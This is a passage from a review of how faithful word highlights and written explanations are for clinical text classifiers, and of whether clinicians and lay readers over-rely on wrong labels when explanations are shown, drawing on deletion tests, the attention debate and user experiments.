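The main objection to these tests is that the classifier was trained on whole reports, so a report with words removed is unlike its training data. Its confidence may then fall because the text is unfamiliar, or stay high for no good reason. The same objection applies to LIME and SHAP, which calculate their scores from reports altered in this way.

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tested their classifier, which predicts whether a patient will have a long hospital stay. They wrote a short, medically sensible note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 copies with random words deleted. The classifier gave a probability of a long stay above 0.75 for 86 of the copies, including one reduced to fragments such as "chronic disease. presented with pain. Vitals." Miok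 and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw. It is hard to judge how serious it is without the probability for the intact note, and a human reader might also guess a long stay from the fragments, which still mention chronic disease and nitroglycerin.

One reply to the objection is to delete random words as well and compare the effects on the classifier's output. Both deletions damage the text, so if deleting the highlighted words has a much larger effect, the damage alone is unlikely to explain it. The comparison is imperfect because deleting a noun may damage a sentence more than deleting "the".

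Another reply is to retrain the classifier on reports with the words already missing, so that the gaps are familiar. This procedure, ROAR, answers the objection, but it tests a different classifier, which can learn to use the next best clue. If the registry retrained its classifier without the template phrase, the new version would learn to use "carcinoma" and might do just as well, even if the old version had relied on the phrase. Retraining shows whether the deleted words were replaceable, which is useful, but a registrar wants to know why the classifier on her screen chose this label.

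### Tests that disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank the same highlights in opposite orders. Suppose a report contains "invasive carcinoma" and later repeats "carcinoma". The classifier's probability of "invasive cancer" is 0.90 for the whole report, 0.60 if only "carcinoma" remains (once or twice) and 0.20 if only "invasive" remains. Highlighting the first "carcinoma" gives a comprehensiveness of 0, because the other mention is still there, and a sufficiency of 0.30. Highlighting "invasive" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.70. "Invasive" is therefore the more faithful highlight by comprehensiveness but the less faithful by sufficiency, for which lower scores are better.

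Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between these two tests and also between each of them and a third, infidelity. Infidelity uses the attribution scores themselves. It adds up the scores of the deleted words, compares the sum with the actual fall in probability, and squares the difference:

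infidelity = average of (sum of the deleted words' scores − actual fall in probability)²

Lower is better, but the average depends on which deletions the tester includes. The two-word report "No carcinoma" shows how much this matters. Its three methods gave three different pairs of scores, and their errors work out as follows:

| Method | Scores for "carcinoma" and "no" | Deleting one word at a time | Also deleting both |
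|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.20, −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| LIME | +0.40, −0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| SHAP | +0.50, −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

With the same classifier and the same report, occlusion is perfect if the tester deletes only single words, but the worst of the three if the tester also deletes both words together.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is more than measurement error, because "accurately represents the classifier's behavior" can mean several things, and the purpose of the explanation has to determine which one applies. They discuss letters that explain why a lender refused credit, but the same reasoning applies to clinical text. A coder who wants to know whether a code would still apply if the doctor removed one diagnosis from the record needs comprehensiveness, while a registrar who reads only the highlighted words needs sufficiency. A developer's claim that highlights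 are faithful is of little use to either of them unless it names the test.

### The dispute over attention

The best-known debate about faithfulness was over attention weights, which can be used directly as highlights in classifiers such as CAML. Jain and Wallace started it with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019).

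One of the two premises of Jain and Wallace's case was that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace found that the weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting single words, although those two measures agreed well with each other. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the case convincing and did not challenge it.

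The premise of exclusivity was that attention weights cannot explain a prediction if very different weights would have led to the same one. Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights in trained classifiers, or searched for the most different weights possible, and found that the predictions often hardly changed. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that such results are likely because the network has already mixed each word's numbers with those of its neighbors before it applies attention. Moving the weight from "carcinoma" to the next word may then make little difference, because that word's numbers also carry information about carcinoma.

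Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to both the experiment and the premise. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so the new weights did not come from any working classifier. A movie review in their data averages 179 words, which gives 179 weights to adjust to reach one probability, and it would be surprising if only one set worked. As for the premise, Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention provides one explanation, which need not be the only one.

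They then ran a fairer version of the experiment, partly on discharge summaries from intensive care, where one task was to detect diabetes. They trained a second classifier to make the same predictions as the first while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Both classifiers scored 0.775 on diabetes detection by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, but their attention weights differed by 0.41, where the maximum is about 0.69. So Jain and Wallace were right that a classifier can reach the same labels with quite different highlights.

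But the original weights were not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter used them in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbors, and it detected diabetes with a score of 0.753. The score was 0.503 with the second classifier's weights and 0.404 with equal weights for all words. In a task that separated acute from chronic anemia, however, the two classifiers' weights worked equally well.

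They also replaced the attention weights in the full classifier with equal ones. The diabetes score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but the score for a classifier of news articles barely fell. They concluded that attention doesn't explain a classifier's decisions if the classifier doesn't need it.

A reader who wants a reasonable ground for the label can accept that other grounds exist, but one who wants to catch the classifier relying on a template phrase cannot, because a second classifier might rely on the same phrase and highlight something else. For this second purpose, Jain and Wallace had the stronger argument, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that their own results should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that other researchers asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention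 when other measures of word importance already existed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical treatment, notes that both sides had argued mainly from experiments.

### Kidney stones, diagnosis codes and tumor sites

Three studies from 2025 test highlights or expert-marked passages on real clinical reports. Miok and colleagues used LIME on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones, where the classifier predicted whether the stay was longer than the median. For 20 summaries, they deleted LIME's top ten words one by one. The classifier's confidence usually dropped sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after three or four. Deleting random words had a weaker and more gradual effect. LIME had therefore found words that the classifier depended on, but a display of all ten would include six or seven that hardly mattered.

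Many of the top words were not medical. Among the most frequent were "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. After Miok and colleagues filtered these out, the list contained "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera). They treat the odd words as a weakness of the explanation, but the problem may lie in the classifier. "Your" probably comes from standard instructions to the patient, and the classifier may well have learned that these differ after a long stay. In that case LIME was faithful, and the filter made the display more plausible by hiding a word that people should know the classifier used. Miok and colleagues also warn that LIME's highlights can change from run to run, but they did not measure this.

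Beckh and colleagues measured only plausibility. *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the usual reason for relying on human marks, which is that nobody knows which words in real text are truly predictive. Beckh and colleagues compared the highlights for diagnosis codes with 586 passages that professional coders had marked as evidence in 61 discharge summaries. Their best classifier highlighted at least one of the marked tokens in roughly 80% of cases, but this is a lenient standard, and exact matches were much rarer. When there was no overlap, about half of the highlights still meant the same as the coders' evidence, for instance because the diagnosis appeared elsewhere in the summary.

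The 80% excludes codes that the classifier suggested wrongly, which matter most for over-reliance, because no coder had marked evidence for a wrong code. It does include codes that the classifier failed to suggest, which make up 212 of the 586 cases. Working coders see the wrong suggestions, with highlights attached, but not the codes that the classifier missed.

For high blood pressure, the software highlighted "ACE", from the name of a class of drugs, and for shingles it highlighted the drug acyclovir. Beckh and colleagues ask whether the classifier was mistaken or correct. Doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition, so a drug is weak evidence for a diagnosis, but a classifier could easily learn to use it. A plausibility score penalizes such a highlight even when it is faithful. The length of the highlights may be a more practical clue to missed codes. Across 50 trained classifiers,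 the software was more likely to miss a code when it highlighted few words for it.

The cancer-registry study approached the question from the experts' side. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, had 128,649 pathology reports from New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah, and 99,125 passages that registry specialists had marked as the reason for the tumor's site. The passages averaged 14 words, about 4% of a report. Metzner and colleagues trained one classifier on full reports, one on the marked passages alone and one on the reports with those passages removed, and tested all three on full reports:

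| Training text | Share of tumor sites correct |
|---|---|
| Full reports | 88.5% |
| Reports without the marked passages | 88.1% |
| Marked passages only | 80.1% |

Retraining the classifier without the passages that experts considered decisive barely reduced its performance, and a second type of classifier did no worse without them. The experts' marks are plausible almost by definition, but the classifier didn't need the marked passages for training, presumably because pathology reports repeat information. The retraining experiment can't show that the classifier trained on full reports ignored those passages. The marks also came from reports on which a specialist had disagreed with the software's first suggestion, so they may not be typical.

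Metzner and colleagues also tried adding the marked passages to the training data. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 88.8%, whereas adding the same number of ordinary reports raised it to 90.3%. With the second type of classifier, the extra passages made the attention weights overlap more with the experts' marks. A registry could use this to make highlights look more plausible, but the experiment offers no evidence that the highlights became more faithful.

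### What happens to "no"

Negation is a hard case for all of these tests. *Implicit Negative Feedback in Clinical Information Retrieval* (2016) cites an estimate that negation affects between 39% and 83% of clinical observations.

Highlighting "no" does not improve a display's score on the standard deletion tests. In the two-word report, the classifier gives "malignant" a probability of 0.30 for "no carcinoma" and 0.90 for "carcinoma" alone. If the display highlights only "carcinoma", sufficiency is 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60. Lower counts as better, so this display beats one that highlights both words, which scores 0. Metzner and colleagues use a version that treats negative differences as zero, which would rate the two displays equally. Comprehensiveness is 0.20 for both displays. Infidelity does better because it uses signed scores. Setting LIME's score for "no" to zero raises its average error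 over all three deletions from 0.04 to 0.15.

Human marks can have the same gap. Under the annotation rules in *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), annotators leave the negation word out of the marked text where possible. In "no evidence of intracranial bleeding", they mark the bleeding and record the negation separately. This is sensible for extracting events, but anyone who judged a heatmap against such marks would penalize it for coloring "no".

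Experiments on negation itself are few and indirect. Budrionis, Chomutare and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of NegEx on ICD-10 Code Prediction in Swedish*, used a rule-based negation detector to process discharge summaries before classification. This slightly helped an older type of classifier but made no difference to BERT, a neural language model, perhaps because BERT already handled negation or because negation rarely affected the codes in question.

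*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) examined attribution scores for the negation word in a model that matches chest X-rays to sentences, which is a different kind of model from a text classifier. The word's share rose slightly, from 0.107 to 0.127, after training on pairs with opposite meanings.

*ShifaMind* (2026), a classifier for diagnosis codes, uses negation rules to help decide whether a medical concept is present. But to test whether a concept affects the code, it masks both negated and non-negated mentions of the concept's name. The effects of masking "diabetes" and "no diabetes" together may cancel out.

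A more direct test would delete only the negation. Taking "No" out of "No evidence of carcinoma" leaves ordinary English that the classifier has seen many times, so the objection about broken text largely disappears. The classifier labeled the benign biopsy report "invasive breast cancer" with a score of 0.81, and "no" had almost no color in the heatmap. If the score stays near 0.81 without the "no", the classifier ignored the negation and the pale color was accurate. If the score jumps, the classifier had used the word and the heatmap failed to show it. The test takes one extra run of the classifier for each negation, but none of the three clinical studies from 2025 included it.

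## How do clinicians read and rate highlights?

Developers can run deletion tests before their software reaches a hospital, but clinicians see only the colored words. Researchers have mostly studied how clinicians interpret them by asking for ratings. They show clinicians an explanation and ask whether it makes sense, whether it is useful and whether they would trust it. Four such studies on clinical text included only 44 people in total, and more than half were nurses in a single survey.

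### Thirty-two clinicians and four kinds of explanation

That survey is by Hou and Wang, who recruited 32 clinicians in the United States through Upwork, a website for freelance work. Twenty-five were nurses or nurse practitioners and three were doctors. They read admission notes from intensive care, each with a classifier's prediction of whether the patient would die in the hospital, and saw one example of each of four explanations in random order:

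- LIME highlights, with one color for words that pointed to death and another for words that pointed to survival
- attention highlights, in a single color
- the three most similar past patients who had the predicted outcome
- a free-text rationale, in which GPT-4 gave reasons for and against the prediction

When participants ranked the four, 15 put the rationales first and 12 put LIME first. Nobody put attention first, and 21 of the 32 complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. Several of them were annoyed that it highlighted words such as "of" and "with", and one called the highlights "random". Fourteen participants said LIME's words matched their own thinking, and they praised it for marking "intubated", "unresponsive" and an elderly patient's age. They also complained, for example, that LIME marked the same word repeatedly.

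GPT-4's explanations were the most popular, even though they had the weakest connection to the classifier because GPT-4 couldn't look inside it. The attention weights, which came directly from the classifier, were the least popular. Researchers dispute whether such weights are faithful, but the participants couldn't judge faithfulness for any of the four explanations. They could only judge whether an explanation was readable and made medical sense, and GPT-4 is very good at producing text that meets both criteria.

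Eighteen participants said the rationales increased their confidence, and 12 said the same of LIME. Fewer said that any of the explanations increased their trust, though more said so of similar patients and rationales than of either kind of highlight. Hou and Wang suggest that using past cases resembles the way clinicians draw on experience. Yet participants liked similar patients least for use in real clinical settings, so people may not want to work with an explanation even if it increases their trust.

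The survey gives some support to the hope that highlights save time. Nine of the 12 people who preferred LIME thought it would save considerable or significant time, as did ten of the 15 who preferred rationales. One participant said that highlights save time in urgent work and that rationales would be better for deeper reasoning when there is more time. These are participants' guesses, since nobody measured the time saved.

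Before the survey, Hou and Wang checked the examples to make sure none contained obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This was reasonable for comparing formats, because each participant saw only one example per method, and a bad example could have sharply lowered that method's rating. But it means the survey can't measure over-trust. A clinician who believes everything on the screen and one who checks every word may give a sensible explanation the same high rating. They would differ over a bad explanation or a wrong prediction, and participants did not have to accept or override any predictions.

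Clinicians who used this classifier would often see wrong predictions. Its micro-F1 score was 87.86 out of 100, which normally equals the percentage of correct predictions in a task with two outcomes. About 90% of the test patients survived, so a program that always predicted survival would have been right slightly more often. In a working hospital, nobody would screen the explanations first, and the ratings would probably be lower.

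Predicting death also differs from sorting reports because the prediction is about the future, so the reader can't check it against the note. A coder or registrar who doubts a label can look for the answer in the report, and might therefore depend less on the explanation or be less impressed by it.

### Ratings of highlights for diagnosis codes

Dolk and colleagues asked seven physicians and one professional coder, all with experience of diagnosis coding, to rate explanations for 15 Swedish discharge summaries. The raters saw each summary twice, once with LIME's ten most important words and once with SHAP's, and scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for how trustworthy, satisfying and useful it was.

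SHAP averaged about 3.0 on all three questions and LIME about 2.4. The differences were statistically significant, but the test treated the 120 pairs of scores as independent although they came from only eight people and 15 summaries. LIME was also at a disadvantage because it had only 100 altered copies of each summary. It seems more telling that neither method averaged above the middle of the scale, although the classifier was very accurate on the 18 codes it had to choose from. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of around 1.5 points on a scale that spans four.

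A single physician rated CAML's highlights. For each of 100 codes that the classifier had predicted, Mullenbach and colleagues showed him a snippet from each of four methods, without naming the method. He marked a snippet "informative" if it adequately explained the code, and could mark especially good ones "highly informative". CAML's attention weights produced 46 informative snippets, 22 of which he marked highly informative.

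That result is hard to interpret because a simple text search did about as well as the highlights that were supposed to show how the classifier worked. The search ignored the classifier and picked out the four words in the discharge summary most similar to the code's official description. The physician found 48 of its snippets informative and 20 highly informative. The comparison slightly favored the search, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where it found no matching words, about 12% of the total. Even so, a physician's approval can't be evidence that a snippet had anything to do with the classifier.

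Even the order of the four methods is uncertain. When Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to repeat the analysis, the record of which method had produced which snippet was missing. They rebuilt the methods as well as they could and gave each one the snippet it scored highest, for the 99 codes they could trace to a single summary:

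| Method | Informative, as published (of 100) | Informative, as reconstructed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the code's description | 48 | 48 |
| CAML attention | 46 | 54 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 43 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 46 |

CAML moves from second place to first, and the network without attention gains ten snippets. Neither column is clearly the right one, so a difference of a few snippets is weak evidence.

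Wood-Doughty and colleagues also trained a small program to imitate the physician, so that they could rate new explanations without him. Its ratings matched his on 67.2% of snippets it had not seen, while answering "not informative" every time would have matched about 58%. The program rated 65 snippets from their own method as informative and 44 from CAML. These counts extrapolate far from one doctor's opinion, and once the researchers allowed for the program's uncertainty, the ranges overlapped (39 to 59 for their method and 33 to 52 for CAML).

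### A blinded comparison of written reasoning

The fourth study, *TT-XAI* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2025), tested written explanations instead of highlights. A language model explained in a few steps why a patient with kidney stones would have a long hospital stay. One version of the prompt contained only the discharge summary, and the other also listed keywords that software had extracted from it. Another language model shortened each explanation to at most three bullet points. Three medical specialists scored ten pairs of explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity and clinical usefulness, without knowing which prompt had produced which explanation.

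The version with keywords averaged 3.15 and the version without them 2.58. Most of that gap comes from one specialist, whose average was 1.55 without keywords and 3.00 with them. The second specialist's average rose from 2.73 to 3.11 with keywords, while the third's fell slightly, from 3.45 to 3.33. Without the first specialist, the gap shrinks from 0.57 to 0.13.

Ten whole-number scores can't average 2.73. All six figures fit 11 explanations of one type and nine of the other, so one explanation may have been put in the wrong group. The result is at best a hint that keywords help a language model write explanations that specialists like. It is only loosely relevant to highlights, as another case in which experts gave middling scores and disagreed with each other.

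### How readers misread the colors

All ratings of heatmaps depend on whether people read the colors as the designer intended. In the experiments by Schuff and colleagues, color strength had by far the largest influence on how important a word seemed, so readers mostly got the main message. But word length and other factors distorted it.

The most important distortion for clinicians came from readers' own opinions about which words matter. Schuff and colleagues told their English-speaking participants that the model classified reviews as positive or negative. Participants rated strongly positive or negative words as more important to the model than their color justified. They seem to have partly rated how important the words would have been to their own judgment. One participant gave a full stop only 3 out of 7 despite its red color, because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important.

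Readers also judged colors by comparison, so a word seemed less important when other words in the sentence had stronger colors. Ratings were lower in longer sentences, perhaps because a wider range of shades made people hesitate to give the highest ratings. Some treated a very pale color as no color at all. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences, so how a person reads the first few heatmaps is a poor predictor of how they will read later ones.

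Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again in English with 60 people and scores from a real classifier. Only the effect of word length appeared in all three experiments. The effects of sentence length, practice and comparison with other words each appeared in two. The effect of strongly positive or negative words was significant only in the first, although German participants also wrote comments that mixed their own opinions with the model's output. Bar charts solved the problem of word length but left most of the other effects in place.

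Neighboring words also affect how important a highlighted word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 100 online workers rated the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. When the colors were random, a moderately colored word seemed more important if it followed a more strongly colored word in the same set phrase, as "York" follows "New", and less important if it was next to a more strongly colored but unrelated word. This is relevant to a pale "no" before a dark "carcinoma", but it doesn't settle how a reader would see it, because the stronger word is on the right, and the experiments with random colors and with real SHAP scores gave different results for right-hand neighbors within a phrase.

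None of these participants were reading as medical experts. Clinicians have much stronger opinions about which words matter in a clinical text than laypeople have about a restaurant review, and that could make the most important distortion worse. One of Hou and Wang's participants liked the attention highlights on "cardiac" and "received CPR" because "my brain thinks those are important too".

### Does "matches my thinking" mean the label is right?

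When the highlighted words are the ones a clinician would have chosen, it is natural to infer that the label is probably right. Hou and Wang encourage this inference by filing comments that highlights matched the clinician's expectations under the theme "explanation is accurate".

A match between the highlights and the expert's thinking is evidence for a label only if matches are more common with right labels than with wrong ones. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reports correctly, and its highlights match the expert's thinking on 72 of those 90. If they also match on seven of the ten wrong ones, 72 of the 79 matches have right labels. That is 91%, barely better than the 90% the expert could have assumed without the highlights. If they match on only two of the ten wrong ones, the figure rises to 97%, and a match would be useful evidence.

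The key question is therefore how often highlights look right when the label is wrong, which none of the four rating studies reported. There is reason to think it happens often. One example is the misread negation, where "carcinoma" is highlighted in a dark color. The text search in CAML's evaluation found convincing snippets without using any information about how the classifier reached its prediction. It would also select "breast cancer" from a patient's family history as support for a breast cancer code.

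Highlights that don't fit the expert's thinking are also an unreliable sign that a label is wrong. In the example with seven matches among the wrong labels, 21 reports have such highlights, and 18 of those have the right label. An expert who overrode all 21 labels would correct three errors and introduce 18 new ones.

"My thinking" also varies a good deal between experts. For *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (2018), three physicians with 15, 22 and 32 years of experience independently marked the evidence for five common diagnosis codes in 25 patient records. The overlap between two physicians, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (exactly the same text), ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 and averaged 0.28. They agreed more on tabular data, with scores from 0.42 to 0.55. The same highlight could easily match one physician's thinking and not another's, even though whether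 the code is correct doesn't depend on the physician.

### What a rating says about behavior

Ratings are still useful for some purposes. They quickly show that clinicians dislike highlighted prepositions, and they suggest that people in a hurry may prefer colored words to paragraphs. They also matter because clinicians probably won't use a display they strongly dislike, even if it is faithful.

However, a rating is a poor substitute for a decision, because a good display should sometimes get a bad rating. If the label is wrong and the heatmap puts its darkest color on "of", the display has helped a clinician who finds the explanation untrustworthy, but that answer counts against the display on a questionnaire.

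Suppose experts rate two highlighting methods on 15 reports, 12 with the right label and three with the wrong one. The first method's highlights look convincing on every report, so it scores 4 each time and averages 4.0. The second method scores 4 on the reports with the right label but only 1 on those with the wrong one, because its highlights make the mistakes obvious. Its average is lower, at 3.4, although it is the one that would help a coder.

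Dolk and colleagues deliberately included both right and wrong codes but reported only one average for each method. Their classifier made few errors, so wrong codes probably don't explain why SHAP scored higher than LIME. Mullenbach and colleagues also reported one count for all 100 codes. Their sample probably contained far more errors, since about three in ten of CAML's highest-confidence codes were wrong. When their physician rejected a snippet, he may have been rejecting a poor highlight or, correctly, a wrong code.

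## Do highlights make readers accept wrong labels?

Researchers can learn whether highlights lead readers to accept wrong labels by recording the readers' decisions, but not by collecting ratings. For a fair test, they need texts with known correct labels and a classifier that mislabels some of them. One group of readers sees only the classifier's label, and another sees the label with highlights. The researchers then count how often each group accepts right labels and, separately, wrong ones.

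### How the gains and losses add up

Suppose registrars sort biopsy reports into "malignant" and "not malignant" with a classifier's help, and an invented experiment gives these results:

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 80% | 40% |
| Label and highlights | 90% | 60% |

Highlights made the registrars more likely to accept any label, right or wrong. Whether this helps depends on how many labels are wrong to begin with. With only two possible labels, a registrar who overrides a wrong one always ends up with the right one, so

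team accuracy = p × (share of right labels accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong labels overridden)

where p is the classifier's own accuracy. If p is 0.85, the team gets 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 77% of reports right without highlights and 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 82.5% with them. If p is 0.60, the same calculation gives 72% without highlights and 70% with them. Highlights gain ten points on right labels and lose twenty on wrong ones, so the two cancel out when right labels are twice as common as wrong ones, at a classifier accuracy of two thirds.

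With the better classifier, the highlights improved the team's accuracy only because the registrars accepted more of the classifier's labels. The highlights still made the registrars worse at telling right labels from wrong ones, as the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels shrank from 40 points to 30. The team's accuracy of 82.5% was also lower than the 85% that the classifier achieves alone. A researcher who happens to test an accurate classifier will therefore probably conclude that highlights help, even if they make readers worse at spotting wrong labels.

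Team accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In 100 reports with 15 wrong labels, registrars keep 8.5 more correct labels with highlights than without, but they accept nine wrong labels instead of six. If accepting a wrong label does more than about three times as much harm as changing a correct one, the highlights do harm overall, even with the better classifier.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. The real reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers wrote the fake ones. A simple classifier labeled 87% of the test reviews correctly. Eighty workers saw each version of the display, and each worker judged 20 reviews. The heatmap version colored the ten words with the most weight in shades of blue, regardless of which label they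 supported.

| What the workers saw | Reviews judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and label | 61.9% |
| Review, label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Review, label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Review, label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Showing workers the label raised their accuracy by about 11 points, and adding the heatmap raised it by about 11 more. The heatmap without the label helped only slightly, so it seems mainly to have made workers more willing to follow the label.

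Workers with the heatmap followed 78.7% of all labels and got 72.5% of reviews right. Because there were only two possible labels, these figures mean that they accepted about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan report no statistically significant difference between this group's acceptance of right and wrong labels.

Workers who saw the label without a heatmap were 61.9% accurate. If they had accepted right and wrong labels equally often, they would have needed to accept 66% of each to reach that accuracy. Lai and Tan found that every group accepted right labels at least somewhat more often than wrong ones, so this group must have accepted fewer than 66% of the wrong labels. The heatmap therefore raised acceptance of wrong labels by around eight points or more. It also raised acceptance of right labels by at least 13 points, and since right labels were far more common,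 accuracy went up.

Lai and Tan also tried a heatmap that colored the same number of words at random. Workers followed 73.4% of labels with it, five points fewer than with the real heatmap. By the same reasoning, they followed at most about 66% with the label alone, so random coloring accounts for more than half of the real heatmap's effect.

Workers also followed the classifier more than those told nothing about its accuracy when they were told it was only 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss. The effect nearly disappeared when they were also told that this meant it was right 5 out of 10 times.

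The task limits how far these results apply. Unaided workers were no better than chance, so they had little to lose by following a classifier that was right 87% of the time. They also had almost no way to check the highlights. One worker tried to use "my" and "I" as signs of a fake because an example had highlighted them, but those words don't show whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* that real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader.

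Naveed and colleagues compared LRP highlights with explanations written by a language model in a study of 166 participants. Participants rated the written explanations higher on several measures, including trust and persuasiveness. Persuasiveness is an advantage only when the label is right, though Naveed and colleagues count it in favor of the written explanations.

### Beer, books and law-school questions

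Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier experiments where explanations seemed to help, including Lai and Tan's, the machine would have done better without the humans. They therefore chose tasks at which people and the classifier were about equally good. Two tasks were to decide whether a review was positive or negative, one using beer reviews and the other book reviews. The third was to answer four-choice questions from a prep book for the American law-school admission test (LSAT).

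The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 per group after screening. Workers judged either 50 reviews or 20 LSAT questions. The comparison group saw the label and a confidence score, so highlights had to be more useful than a number most classifiers can provide. The highlights for reviews came from LIME. For the LSAT questions, one researcher wrote short arguments for the answers, since it was unclear how highlights could convey logic.

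On beer reviews, unaided workers got 82% right and the classifier got 84%. Together they reached 89% with the confidence score and 88% with highlights added. Neither highlights nor written arguments significantly changed accuracy in any of the three tasks.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the suggested answer raised accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong, which the overall figures don't show. With a classifier that is right 84% of the time, one extra percentage point of acceptance for right labels offsets about five extra points for wrong ones, so overall accuracy can stay flat even when over-reliance rises considerably.

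The exception was book reviews, where workers with highlights did about 5% better than those with only the confidence score when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could easily spot these mistakes. Workers learned after every review whether they had been right, so they could also see that the classifier sometimes made obvious mistakes. More workers reported mostly ignoring the classifier on book reviews (30%) than on beer reviews (23%).

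Some workers saw highlights in two colors, one for positive words and one for negative words. In a pilot study on beer reviews, this led to less over-reliance than highlighting only the words that supported the label. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the likely reason with a book review that opens positively and ends negatively. If only the opening is highlighted, a reader may stop there. But in the main study, two colors were no better overall than one. A version that used the second color only for labels the model was less confident about made workers agree with those labels less often, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

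Workers' accounts suggest they used highlights more to read faster than to check the classifier. Of those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said they read faster with them, while 17% said they used them to check the classifier's reasoning.

### Highlights and written reasons

The more recent *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares highlights directly with written reasons. In its experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 lay readers judged whether a tutor's short message to a student was effective praise. GPT-4 supplied the labels, highlights and reasons. Participants judged 20 messages with each display, and four of the 20 labels were wrong. The "no label" figures show how often participants, without seeing GPT-4's label, made the same mistakes as GPT-4 or mistakes it had avoided.

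| Display | Wrong labels: tutors | Wrong labels: lay readers | Right labels rejected: tutors | Right labels rejected: lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Label only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Label and highlights | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Label and reasons | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

Most of the harm came from seeing a wrong label, which raised the error rate by 14 points for tutors and 22 points for lay readers. Adding highlights lowered the error rate by about one point for tutors and raised it by about four points for lay readers, but the overall effect was not significant. Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Neither highlights nor written reasons significantly improved accuracy, and both groups scored below the 80% that GPT-4 achieved alone, whichever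 display they saw.

The result for highlights is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the wrong labels presumably had little or no highlighting to support them. GPT-4 highlighted the passages that it thought met the standard for effective praise, but three of the four wrong labels classed effective praise as ineffective. In the misread biopsy report, by contrast, the word "carcinoma" is darkly highlighted, which supports the wrong label "invasive breast cancer".

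Highlights also nearly doubled the time readers spent on each message, from about 6 to 11 seconds for tutors and from 7 to 13 for lay readers. The messages were short, so highlights could save little reading time.

Written reasons don't always increase over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to evaluate a language model's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no reasons. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

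| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of a few points. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier question-answering experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which people opened links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. They think people used the evidence more because it was on the same screen, but acknowledge that the fact-checking task may also have seemed more serious.

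Written reasons replaced some of this checking. In the group without reasons, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the model more tended to use its reasons more and the evidence less.

Two features of the design make the low over-reliance hard to interpret. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Participants could also choose "do more research", which is easier than overriding a label because it doesn't commit them to a different answer, but a coder with a queue of records usually has to decide.

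### Persuasion or cheaper checking?

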